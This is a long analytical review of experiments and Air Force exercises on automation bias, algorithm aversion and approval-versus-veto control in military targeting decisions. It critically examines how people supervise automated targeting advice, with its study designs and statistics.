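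People may have kept up their performance by relying more on the computer, or the pressure may have been too mild to affect them. The study does not show which explanation is right. It also provides no evidence of automation bias, because the computer never proposed an invalid plan for people to catch.

Some participants showed signs of algorithm aversion. They refused to use the automation because they did not know the algorithm, or because they had heard that its plans were not optimal and thought they could do better. Boussemart and colleagues observed that the change of orders seemed to affect these people most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best result under time pressure came from a person who accepted the computer's plan and then swapped the assignments of one pair of missiles.

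That is sensible when the software makes only small mistakes, but it would be risky with software whose plans might target a school. People also did better in their second exercise than in their first, regardless of which exercise they did first, so they were still learning the system during the test. Trained strike planners might have reacted quite differently to the new orders.

### Approval by experienced pilots

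Inexperience only partly explains bad approvals. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto control "management by exception". Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. The flight deck automation proposed how to carry out the instructions and acted only if the pilot agreed.

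Every descent contained a conflict, either between goals within the instruction or between a sound instruction and the way the automation was going to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and approved the action, especially when time was short. They did particularly badly with the second kind of conflict, and worst when the automation would do more than they expected. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Sarter, reports the same pattern, but it probably describes the same research and should not count as independent confirmation.

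The researchers blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. Military software could cause the same problem. Suppose an officer approves a missile strike on the lead truck, and the program also moves the surveillance drone away from the loading yard to film the result. The officer has checked the target, the weapon and the civilians nearby, but may not notice that nobody will be watching the yard when the missile lands. A screen listing everything the system will do after approval would help more than a second request to confirm the strike.

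These results are strong evidence against the idea that people who must consent to an action will understand what they are agreeing to. They do not support veto control, however, because none of the pilots worked under it. Pilots who overlooked a conflict while the automation waited for their consent would hardly have noticed it more often if the automation had been about to act without their consent.

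### Approval and veto side by side

Few experiments directly compare approval with veto. Heath Ruff and colleagues ran two, in 2002 and 2004, in which each participant supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, approval had significant advantages over manual control. In the first study it also gave the best performance and situational awareness, ahead of veto, but that advantage disappeared in the second. Cummings and Mitchell point out that both studies applied a single level of automation to the whole job, including steering, navigation and mission management. The results therefore do not show what happens when the computer always flies the drone and only the decision to fire changes from approval to veto.

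Their own experiment, from the mid-2000s, tried to isolate the mission. Twelve people, a mix of students, trainee officers and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones that had orders to destroy a set of air defence targets. The drones always flew themselves. Three people worked with each of the following kinds of support:

| Support | Approximate level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
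|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Showed the schedule as a table of text | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule | The operator |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline and carried out the strikes | The computer, unless the operator vetoed the action |

Under veto control, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each weapon was due to arm or fire, and the operator could use it to stop the action. The experimenters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could then destroy the cancelled target. Every participant completed one session with seven unexpected events and another with thirteen.

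The operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. There were nominally two chances to make this error in a quiet session and three in a busy one, or about sixty across the twelve operators. The actual number was somewhat lower because some operators never got a drone to the target. Operators with a veto destroyed more cancelled targets than those with passive or active support, as did those with manual control, but the groups did not differ significantly.

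Cummings and Mitchell see automation bias in the veto group. Those operators had the least to do and scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, but they still let the computer fire at targets that their superiors had cancelled. The suspicion is reasonable and fits the studies of monitoring aids. But it is hard to prove, because operators in the manual group made the same kind of mistake without a computer that fired for them. They may have been too busy to read the messages.

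Groups of three are too small to show whether veto control is as safe as the alternatives. If people with a veto destroyed 20% of cancelled targets and people who had to fire by hand destroyed 10%, the veto group would still make no more errors than the other group in about three experiments out of ten, given three people per group and five chances per person. The lack of a significant difference is therefore almost no evidence that veto control is as safe.

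The experiment also lacked a true approval group, because the active aid recommended when to strike but its users then fired by hand. They performed worst in the busy sessions because they kept asking for later strike times to avoid bottlenecks the computer predicted. The display gave a bottleneck fifteen minutes away the same prominence as one about to happen, and operators under stress treated both as equally certain. The recommendations were poor scheduling advice, so their failure is little evidence of how operators would perform when approving a well-founded attack.

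### The timing of a veto

A supervisor with a veto has to decide both whether and when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Planners were proposing to let aircraft operators choose more of their own paths, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions. The researchers taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the proposed rules, then gave them problems that might arise under those rules. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong and may disrupt a flight for nothing, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time left to solve the problem.

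An officer with a veto over the truck strike would face the same choice. A possible child near the yard may be only a few grey pixels with two minutes left. The drone may have a clear picture with ten seconds left, but the officer has to recognise what it shows and press the button before time runs out. A longer veto window helps only if useful information arrives early enough for the officer to act on it.

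The officer also has to notice that something has changed. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, cite a 2004 experiment by Paula Durlach with a military map display. People noticed 79% of changes in the positions of symbols when nothing distracted them, but only 37% when something else happened on the screen at the same moment, such as a window closing. A supervisor who has just dismissed an alert is therefore more likely to miss a vehicle entering the strike area.

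Parasuraman and his co-authors compared three ways of identifying targets in a simulated reconnaissance mission. One group identified targets by hand, another always had a program that recognised targets, and a third got that program only when their detection of changes on the map fell below a set threshold. Both groups with the program were better at detecting changes and had a lower workload than the group working by hand, and the group that got the program only when needed did best on both measures. Keeping people involved in identifying targets may therefore help them supervise better. The experiment did not measure whether participants would have stopped a wrong attack.

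Changing the level of automation between tasks can also confuse people about whether they or the system are in control. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which people assigned jobs to drones and then planned their routes, with similar or different levels of automation for the two steps. People did better on several tasks when the levels were similar, and some errors arose because they were mistaken about what the automation was set to do. The same errors could occur in a force that uses approval for attacks on buildings and veto for attacks on missile launchers. An officer who wrongly believes that the system is waiting for approval may let the countdown for a veto run out.

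One result in the same report does not fit the pattern of automation bias. In an earlier routing experiment, people took longer when automation was high because they stopped to check suggestions from an aid they knew was imperfect. Checking is good behaviour, but people in a command post under attack might not have time for it.

### From simulators to real targets

All of this research dates from 1990 to 2009, except the Air Force summary of 2013 and the pooled analysis of 2014. The aids were mostly scripted programs that gave a ranking, a warning or a proposed action. They could not justify a target in writing or answer questions about it. Written reasons could help an officer find the flaw in a recommendation or make a bad recommendation more convincing, and experiments with ranked lists cannot show which effect would be stronger. *Looks Fine to Me*, the small 2026 experiment on supervising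 an AI coding agent, suggests that newer systems do not remove the problem, but it is weak evidence about strikes.

Error rates in the laboratory are also unrealistically high, because researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a short session. The sensor-to-shooter aid was wrong in 20% or 40% of cases, and all of the pilots' descents contained a conflict. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, and wrong advice did more harm in the sensor-to-shooter task when the aid was more reliable. Both findings suggest that people would catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by an aid that is right 99% of the time. But Rovira and colleagues tested only two levels of reliability, which is too few to project the trend that far.

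A simulation cannot reproduce the consequences of a mistake. Cummings and Mitchell paid participants ten dollars an hour and offered fifty dollars to the best performer. Real deaths might make an officer much more careful, or less careful if the officer thinks that friendly soldiers will die unless the strike goes ahead. A thirty-minute session also cannot show how a person approves targets in the tenth hour of a shift, after weeks in which commanders have praised speed.

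The evidence on recommendations is therefore much stronger than the evidence comparing approval with veto. Different researchers, in experiments with weapons, gauges and aircraft icing, found that a wrong recommendation can make people perform worse than they would with plain facts or no aid. Two studies had different results on whether people catch more of these errors with approval than with veto, and a third had three people in each group. A useful test would give many trained officers the same attack options, with the same few errors and the same time to review them, and change only what happens when they do nothing.

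## Experiments on targeting advice with soldiers, cadets and the public

The earlier experiments with ranked lists, gauges and cockpit displays used scripted aids, and most participants were students or pilots. In more recent studies, the advice concerns a military target and comes from what the researchers describe as AI, and several teams have recruited soldiers or future officers. Some of the results are less alarming than the older ones. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seldom switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when a machine supplied the information than when an intelligence officer did. Experiments on threat identification produced more alarming results. The findings differ in large part because the teams counted different things as mistakes.

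### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. They had five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In each of the ten real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden, and identified it as friendly or enemy.

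After most answers, a supposed team member gave a second opinion. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

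People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they scored from quiz questions, experience with the technology and exposure to the subject. In their model, people with the least background changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. People who know a little about AI may be overconfident in it until they learn enough to know when to check its advice.

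The curve is weak evidence about automation bias because it includes switches that correct mistakes as well as switches that cause them. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the far end of the curve is also based on very little data. The linear versions of the model explain 2% or less of the variation in switching.

People did not consistently prefer either kind of adviser. They changed their answers most often when advised by the well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow the algorithm than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people think even an unfinished algorithm is less likely to make mistakes than an untrained person.

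A more basic problem is that participants did little better than chance in practice. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5 because there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Participants acted roughly as sensible people would. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

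### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave West Point cadets the same task in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus in the course. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

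The researchers measured automation bias only for advice from the algorithm, and only in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer. They counted bias whenever someone switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm had recommended. By this count, the cadets showed bias in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Later in the paper the figures are 8.3% and 18.2%, which come from the same experiment but use different denominators.

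| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The researchers' statistical estimate for wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first pair divides the errors by all the trials, including those in which the algorithm was right and could not have misled anyone. The second pair comes from a statistical model of only the wrong-advice trials, adjusted for differences between participants. Dividing the raw counts by half the trials gives almost the same result. The second, higher pair is the better measure of how people respond to bad advice, though the estimate for cadets is rough because they made so few errors (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%).

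Cadets let through more than 8.3% of the errors, because that figure counts only switches to the wrong answer. Some cadets had already misidentified the aircraft before the algorithm gave its wrong advice, and their wrong answers stood. The paper does not report how often first answers were right in these rounds, but in practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If those rates carried over, about 69% of cadets' final answers and 34% of civilians' would have been right despite wrong advice, giving d values of 0.69 and 0.34 in the earlier calculation. An officer who reviewed all sixty recommendations in the worked example would let through about 0.9 wrong attacks an hour at the cadets' rate and about two at the civilians'. The true values of d are probably lower, since the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

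On this estimate, the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft accounts for 25 points of the 35-point gap, and their lower tendency to switch accounts for the other 10. An army that wants its officers to catch more errors might therefore gain more by teaching them to read drone video than by warning them about automation bias.

#### The 44% figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from bias did not make them more willing to follow the algorithm when it was correct.

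The figure almost certainly includes people who had no reason to change their answer. The researchers coded a person as following the advice only if he or she switched to match it, and as averse if the advice was right and he or she didn't switch. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would count as averse. The paper describes selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its total of 516 trials is too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of advice from the algorithm, about 524 trials would be expected without any such selection.

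The practice scores again allow a rough estimate. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, then in about 200 of the 229 supposed cases of aversion, the cadets simply kept a correct answer. That leaves about 30 refusals of useful advice, or 6% of all the trials. The same calculation for civilians leaves about 300, or 19%. The groups could therefore differ greatly in how often they refused useful advice, despite their nearly identical aversion rates of 44% and 45%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. Recounting only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer would settle the matter.

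#### Training or something else

Cadets responded more to what the survey said about testing than to whether the adviser was a machine. They switched 8.5% of the time for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, but the rates for algorithms and human analysts were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. For civilians, neither label made a significant difference. (The paper's summary tables put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, and it does not reconcile the two.)

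Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated, meaning that it better matches how reliable an adviser is. But in this experiment, well-tested advisers were wrong as often as untested ones, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Paying attention to testing is still a good habit in real life. A proper test of calibration would make the better-tested adviser right more often and measure whether people relied on it by about the right amount.

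The researchers suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, explains the lower rate of bias, but say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. Every cadet attended one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots give confident but false answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. This reasoning is fair for the task itself but less convincing for trust in an algorithm's advice.

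After adjustment for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, sex and age, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were still about 0.4 times the odds for a civilian. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so some of the remaining difference may reflect skill. No adjustment can separate the effect of attending West Point from the effect of answering three years later, because every cadet did both.

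### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the decision an officer faces than those surveys, in which participants identified aircraft, a task with a right answer, and did not have to weigh civilian deaths. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested its effect in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes how participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts, and how the researchers examine which source they defer to more.

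Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. In the second experiment, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

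A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the article's abstract, gives further details. According to this second-hand summary, the more detailed version showed three points of source data for each strike, and men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If the summary is right, approval may depend on who reviews the strikes as well as on the information they see.

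This is the best available evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It doesn't show whether soldiers would catch the machine's mistakes, because it compares approval rates for two sources of information. Suppose officers approve 70% of bad targets from a human and 60% of bad targets from software. By this measure they show algorithm aversion, but they still approve most of the bad targets. To find automation bias, a researcher has to know how accurate the machine is and which of its recommendations are wrong.

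For the same reason, the soldiers' reluctance may not have been a mistake. If a real system misidentifies people more often than intelligence officers do, a soldier should be more reluctant to approve a strike that will kill a family on its advice. If the system is more accurate than the officers, the extra caution protects nobody and may lead the soldier to prefer worse intelligence. The experiment shows that soldiers treated the two sources differently, but not which source deserved more trust.

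The effect of detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, features that explain the AI's output reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The six calls and three trips behind Christo's score give an officer something to judge, but they could also make a bad case more persuasive, particularly if nobody mentions that his cousin serves at the base. The details closed the gap in trust between human and machine information, but that doesn't show whether they improved people's judgement. To test this, researchers would have to add details to both sound and unsound recommendations and check whether approvals rose for the sound ones and fell for the others.

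Aversion to AI advice also need not mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If officers approved 90 of the 100 but only a tenth of the AI system's targets, they would still approve over 1,800 AI-generated targets in a year.

### Direct sight and fading memory

Experiments from the Australian Army Research Centre tested whether AI-generated information would change people's decisions to shoot or hold fire, and found neither bias towards the AI nor aversion to it. After a pilot study, the researchers ran a more controlled choice experiment, which varied the features of a situation and used people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Participants also answered open-ended questions afterwards. The AI's input had no detectable effect on decisions,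 good or bad, and the researchers suggest this was because people were confident enough in what they could see for themselves.

If an experiment detects no effect, people may have ignored the AI, or its influence may have been too small to detect. The researchers warn against concluding that such systems would have no effect in battle. They also question the common assumption that people will always give a machine's data some weight. If people ignore an AI system, it cannot mislead them or stop them from shooting the wrong person.

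Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in 2024, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions more than half the time, and their performance fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen, though participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

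The difference between the two tasks may explain the results. Someone looking directly at a man with a rifle has little need of a second opinion, whereas a participant who glimpsed a picture among several others has only a fading memory of it and cannot look again. An analyst with three minutes and a rating of seven out of ten may be closer to that participant's position, because the analyst mostly cannot see the calls, trips and posts that would test the rating.

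### Trust and approval among American officers

Asking soldiers how much they trust AI is easier than testing how they use it, but their answers can mislead. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them, and calls this a serious problem. His work includes survey experiments in the American military, and he was studying support for hypothetical systems. His respondents did not review individual targets with a known right answer, so his results cannot be used to calculate a rate of automation bias.

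A later experiment, covered by the Washington think tank Brookings, also examined trust and found that American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. A soldier might accept a system that finds targets under close supervision but reject the same system if it could fire by itself, a difference that a general question about trust in AI would miss.

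The West Point survey suggests that general attitudes toward AI may not predict well how people act on advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians leaned the other way. Cadets were also more likely than civilians to call AI both exciting and dangerous. But trust in AI did not significantly predict who followed the algorithm's wrong advice, and cadets followed algorithms and human analysts at nearly the same rate.

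Orders can widen the gap between how much personnel trust an algorithm and how far they follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote the procedures are the cause of any resulting error. An officer might doubt a rating of seven out of ten and still approve the strike because the unit classes everyone with that rating as a member of the enemy force. None of these experiments gave participants a superior who expected them to approve.

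### Why the results differ

| Study | People | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed answers after advice, right or wrong | 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Changes to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice | About 8% of wrong-advice trials for cadets, 18% for civilians |
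| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approvals of strikes based on machine or human information | Less willingness to approve with machine information |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Participants in two threat-identification experiments | Reversed decisions when a robot disagreed at random | More than half of the disagreements |

The two military studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The Israeli team compared responses to machine and human information, and by that measure the cadets showed neither bias nor aversion, since they followed algorithms and analysts almost equally often. The West Point team counted how often people followed wrong advice, and the Israeli comparison gives no figure for that. The results are compatible because soldiers may follow a machine no more readily than a colleague and still accept some of its mistakes.

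Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement probably matters too. In the aircraft surveys, people answered before they heard any advice and then saw a reminder of their answer, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. Targeting software usually gives its recommendation first. The analyst in the story of Christo, for example, saw a rating before forming any opinion of him. The cadets' 8% may therefore understate how often officers would follow a bad recommendation from such software. Answering first offers only limited protection, however, because the participants in Holbrook's experiments also did so and then reversed most of the decisions that the robot disputed.

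How easily people can check the advice explains more of the pattern. The Australian participants trusted what they saw, the cadets in the easier rounds could see enough features to settle the answer, and the people who followed the robot had only their memory. In the nine-country survey, people switched on the algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the students in the older flight simulation had accurate gauges and still followed false recommendations 65% of the time. They were doing other tasks at the same time, and reliable information helps only if people have time to look at it and remember to do so.

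These results do not isolate the effect of time pressure. The aircraft surveys made rounds harder by both shortening the time limit and hiding features, and the harder rounds always came last. The higher rate of switching could come from haste, missing information, tiredness or some mixture. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the same aircraft for different lengths of time, in random order.

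High stakes may explain the Israeli result, since the preference for human information grew with the expected harm to civilians. Brookings cites an earlier study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, though drone operators disputed the finding. But Holbrook's participants also deferred to a robot with no useful information when making simulated decisions to kill. Perhaps high stakes make people look harder for someone reliable to follow, which would lead soldiers to choose a human source when they can, and participants with a poor memory to follow a robot when they have nothing else to ask.

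Refusing a strike in a survey also has no consequences. In war, if an officer turns down a sound attack on an artillery battery, it may be shelling friendly troops an hour later. That risk could make real officers more willing to approve strikes than the Israeli participants were. A reader of Schneier's post also asked whether people behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza are one reason to take the question seriously, although Kahn and colleagues think some of the early reporting was probably wrong.

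Training may explain the West Point results, but the Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often approved actions that conflicted with their instructions, even though they had far more experience of their aircraft than cadets have of targeting. The pilots had to predict what the automation would do next, while the cadets only had to identify an aircraft, and skill at one task does not guarantee skill at the other. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services, who have different training and more experience than cadets.

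Finally, bad advice was unrealistically common in the aircraft surveys, as in the older experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Officers who use reliable software may therefore accept a larger share of its mistakes than the cadets did.

### Doing nothing under approval and veto

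The person made the final decision in the aircraft surveys, in Holbrook's experiments and, as far as the published accounts show, in the Israeli study. None of these studies appears to have tested a supervisor with a veto. Lushenko's work and the experiment covered by Brookings examine attitudes to human oversight, not whether an overseer would step in before a wrong attack.

This gap matters particularly for algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts the software can prevent a strike under approval by doing nothing, but under veto has to press "stop" before the countdown ends. If participants held back partly because they were reluctant to take the step that kills people, the Israeli finding could weaken or even reverse under veto. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.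 An officer who thinks this way may hesitate both to approve a doubtful strike and to stop one that the system has already scheduled.

The West Point study could not test errors of omission either. Participants always had to identify the aircraft, and could revise their answer only after receiving advice. They never had to notice a problem that the algorithm had not flagged, as an officer would have to with the family's unmarked van.

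Researchers could easily adapt the aircraft task to compare approval with veto. Some participants would have to confirm the algorithm's identification before it took effect. For others, the identification would take effect after ten seconds unless they stopped it. Another version could include civilian aircraft that the algorithm fails to mark, to see who notices them.

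## Military exercises with machine-generated attack options

Exercises are closer to real staff work than surveys are, because trained crews use working software to produce plans for a stream of problems. The most detailed public results come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas that began in 2025. The software was much faster than the crews, and in the third event the best tool also made fewer errors. But the published error figures compare the software's options with those that people devised alone. They don't include how often people chose a bad option with the software's help, which an army needs to know before it relies on human approval.

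### Three sprints and their successors

The first event took place in April 2025. American and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that four companies and an Air Force team had written during the event. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision took about a seventh of the time with the new software, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans had alone. Because the crews used the software second, practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

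DASH 2, held in July, had a narrower task called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched some of the event, reported in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software gave battle managers a ranked list to choose from, often with reasons for the ranking.

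British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September. This time the software drafted whole alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. A plan for a bomber might include its route, refuelling, and the jamming or cyberattacks needed to get it past air defences.

| Event | What the software proposed | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Possible actions, from attack to rescue | Decisions about seven times faster | Errors "on par" with human errors |
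| DASH 2 | Ranked weapons for a known target | 10 options in about 8 seconds; people took about 16 minutes for 3 | Errors similar to human errors; one company's tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | Complete plans | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |

If the software in DASH 1 produced three times as many valid solutions with an error rate that was "on par", it also produced about three times as many wrong ones.

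MASH, a larger event in May 2026, combined tools for the three functions that the earlier sprints had tested separately. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. Linking tools can compound their errors. If three tools in a row are each right 97% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right about 91% of the time, or about 73% if each is right 90% of the time.

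Linking also adds people who narrow the choice. In Siegel's *In the Seat*, Ohlund explains that air battle managers lack the authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, so they package options for a general. The general may therefore choose from a list that software and then staff have already shortened.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the organisers collected data on the crew's workload. Such data could eventually help show when people stop checking the machine's options.

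### How fast is the software?

Officials and reporters have given very different figures for DASH 2. Ohlund said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said the machines produced ten options in eight seconds, while humans produced three in sixteen minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per option from Claude's numbers. By the same numbers, the time to deliver a set of options fell by a factor of 120. The 400-fold figure would rise if the software produced more options in the same time, whether or not anyone read them.

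Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew that divided an hour evenly among the problems would have about three minutes for each, or about 0.6 seconds for each solution from one tool.

The crew will carry out only one of the 300 options, so nobody has to read them all. In the earlier worked example, every recommendation was a separate attack, so more recommendations could mean more wrong attacks. In DASH 2, the number of problems limited the number of attacks, and the ranking determined which options a busy crew was likely to consider. The validity of the top few options therefore matters far more than the validity of all 6,000. A tool that is 70% valid overall could be excellent if its invalid options all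 rank near the bottom, but dangerous if they rank near the top. The published results do not include a separate validity figure for the top-ranked options.

### What the 97% and 48% measure

Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH 3 were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. The Air Force scored the plans itself. It is unclear from the public accounts who the scorers were or whether they knew which plans came from software.

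The comparison is between the best of several tools and the human participants in general. Ohlund added other caveats in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including data on missiles and jammers, and some people forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

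So 48% is a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on familiar problems with its own data, but it may be fair for a staff that has to plan with another service's weapons on short notice, the situation the Air Force wanted to test.

The 97% score in DASH 3 doesn't show that the companies had fixed a fault from DASH 2, where some options failed to take the weather into account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives Claude's example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons under cloudy skies. Weather wasn't a full part of DASH 3 because of limits in the simulation, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

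Neither figure covers the worst kind of mistake, attacking the wrong target. DASH 2 began with an identified target, so the software could not have misidentified a man like Christo, only chosen the wrong weapon for him. A tactically valid plan can still destroy the wrong building if the intelligence that everyone received at the start was wrong.

### Did people catch the bad options?

People remained in the loop in the 2025 events. The battle managers in DASH 2 chose from a ranked list, which is level 3 on Sheridan's scale. Claude said that a human would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future". The published accounts mention no test of veto control, no planted errors, and no count of how many bad options the crews noticed.

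There is reason to think crews missed some of the errors in DASH 2. Claude described them as subtle, and an infrared weapon can seem a sensible choice if nobody takes cloud cover into account. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a participant, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he thought the software was needed to suggest options he would not have considered. But the same lack of training would have made errors in those options the hardest for him to spot. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programmes, suggests starting with narrow uses in which operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like. This would make checking easier but give up much of the help that Mucheberger wanted.

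Trust grew during the events. Lt. Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to consider the software a good starting point, though she called some of its output "about 80% solutions". Someone who expects to finish the last fifth of a plan is probably still reading it critically. A two-week event is too short to show whether she would keep doing so after a month of nearly perfect plans.

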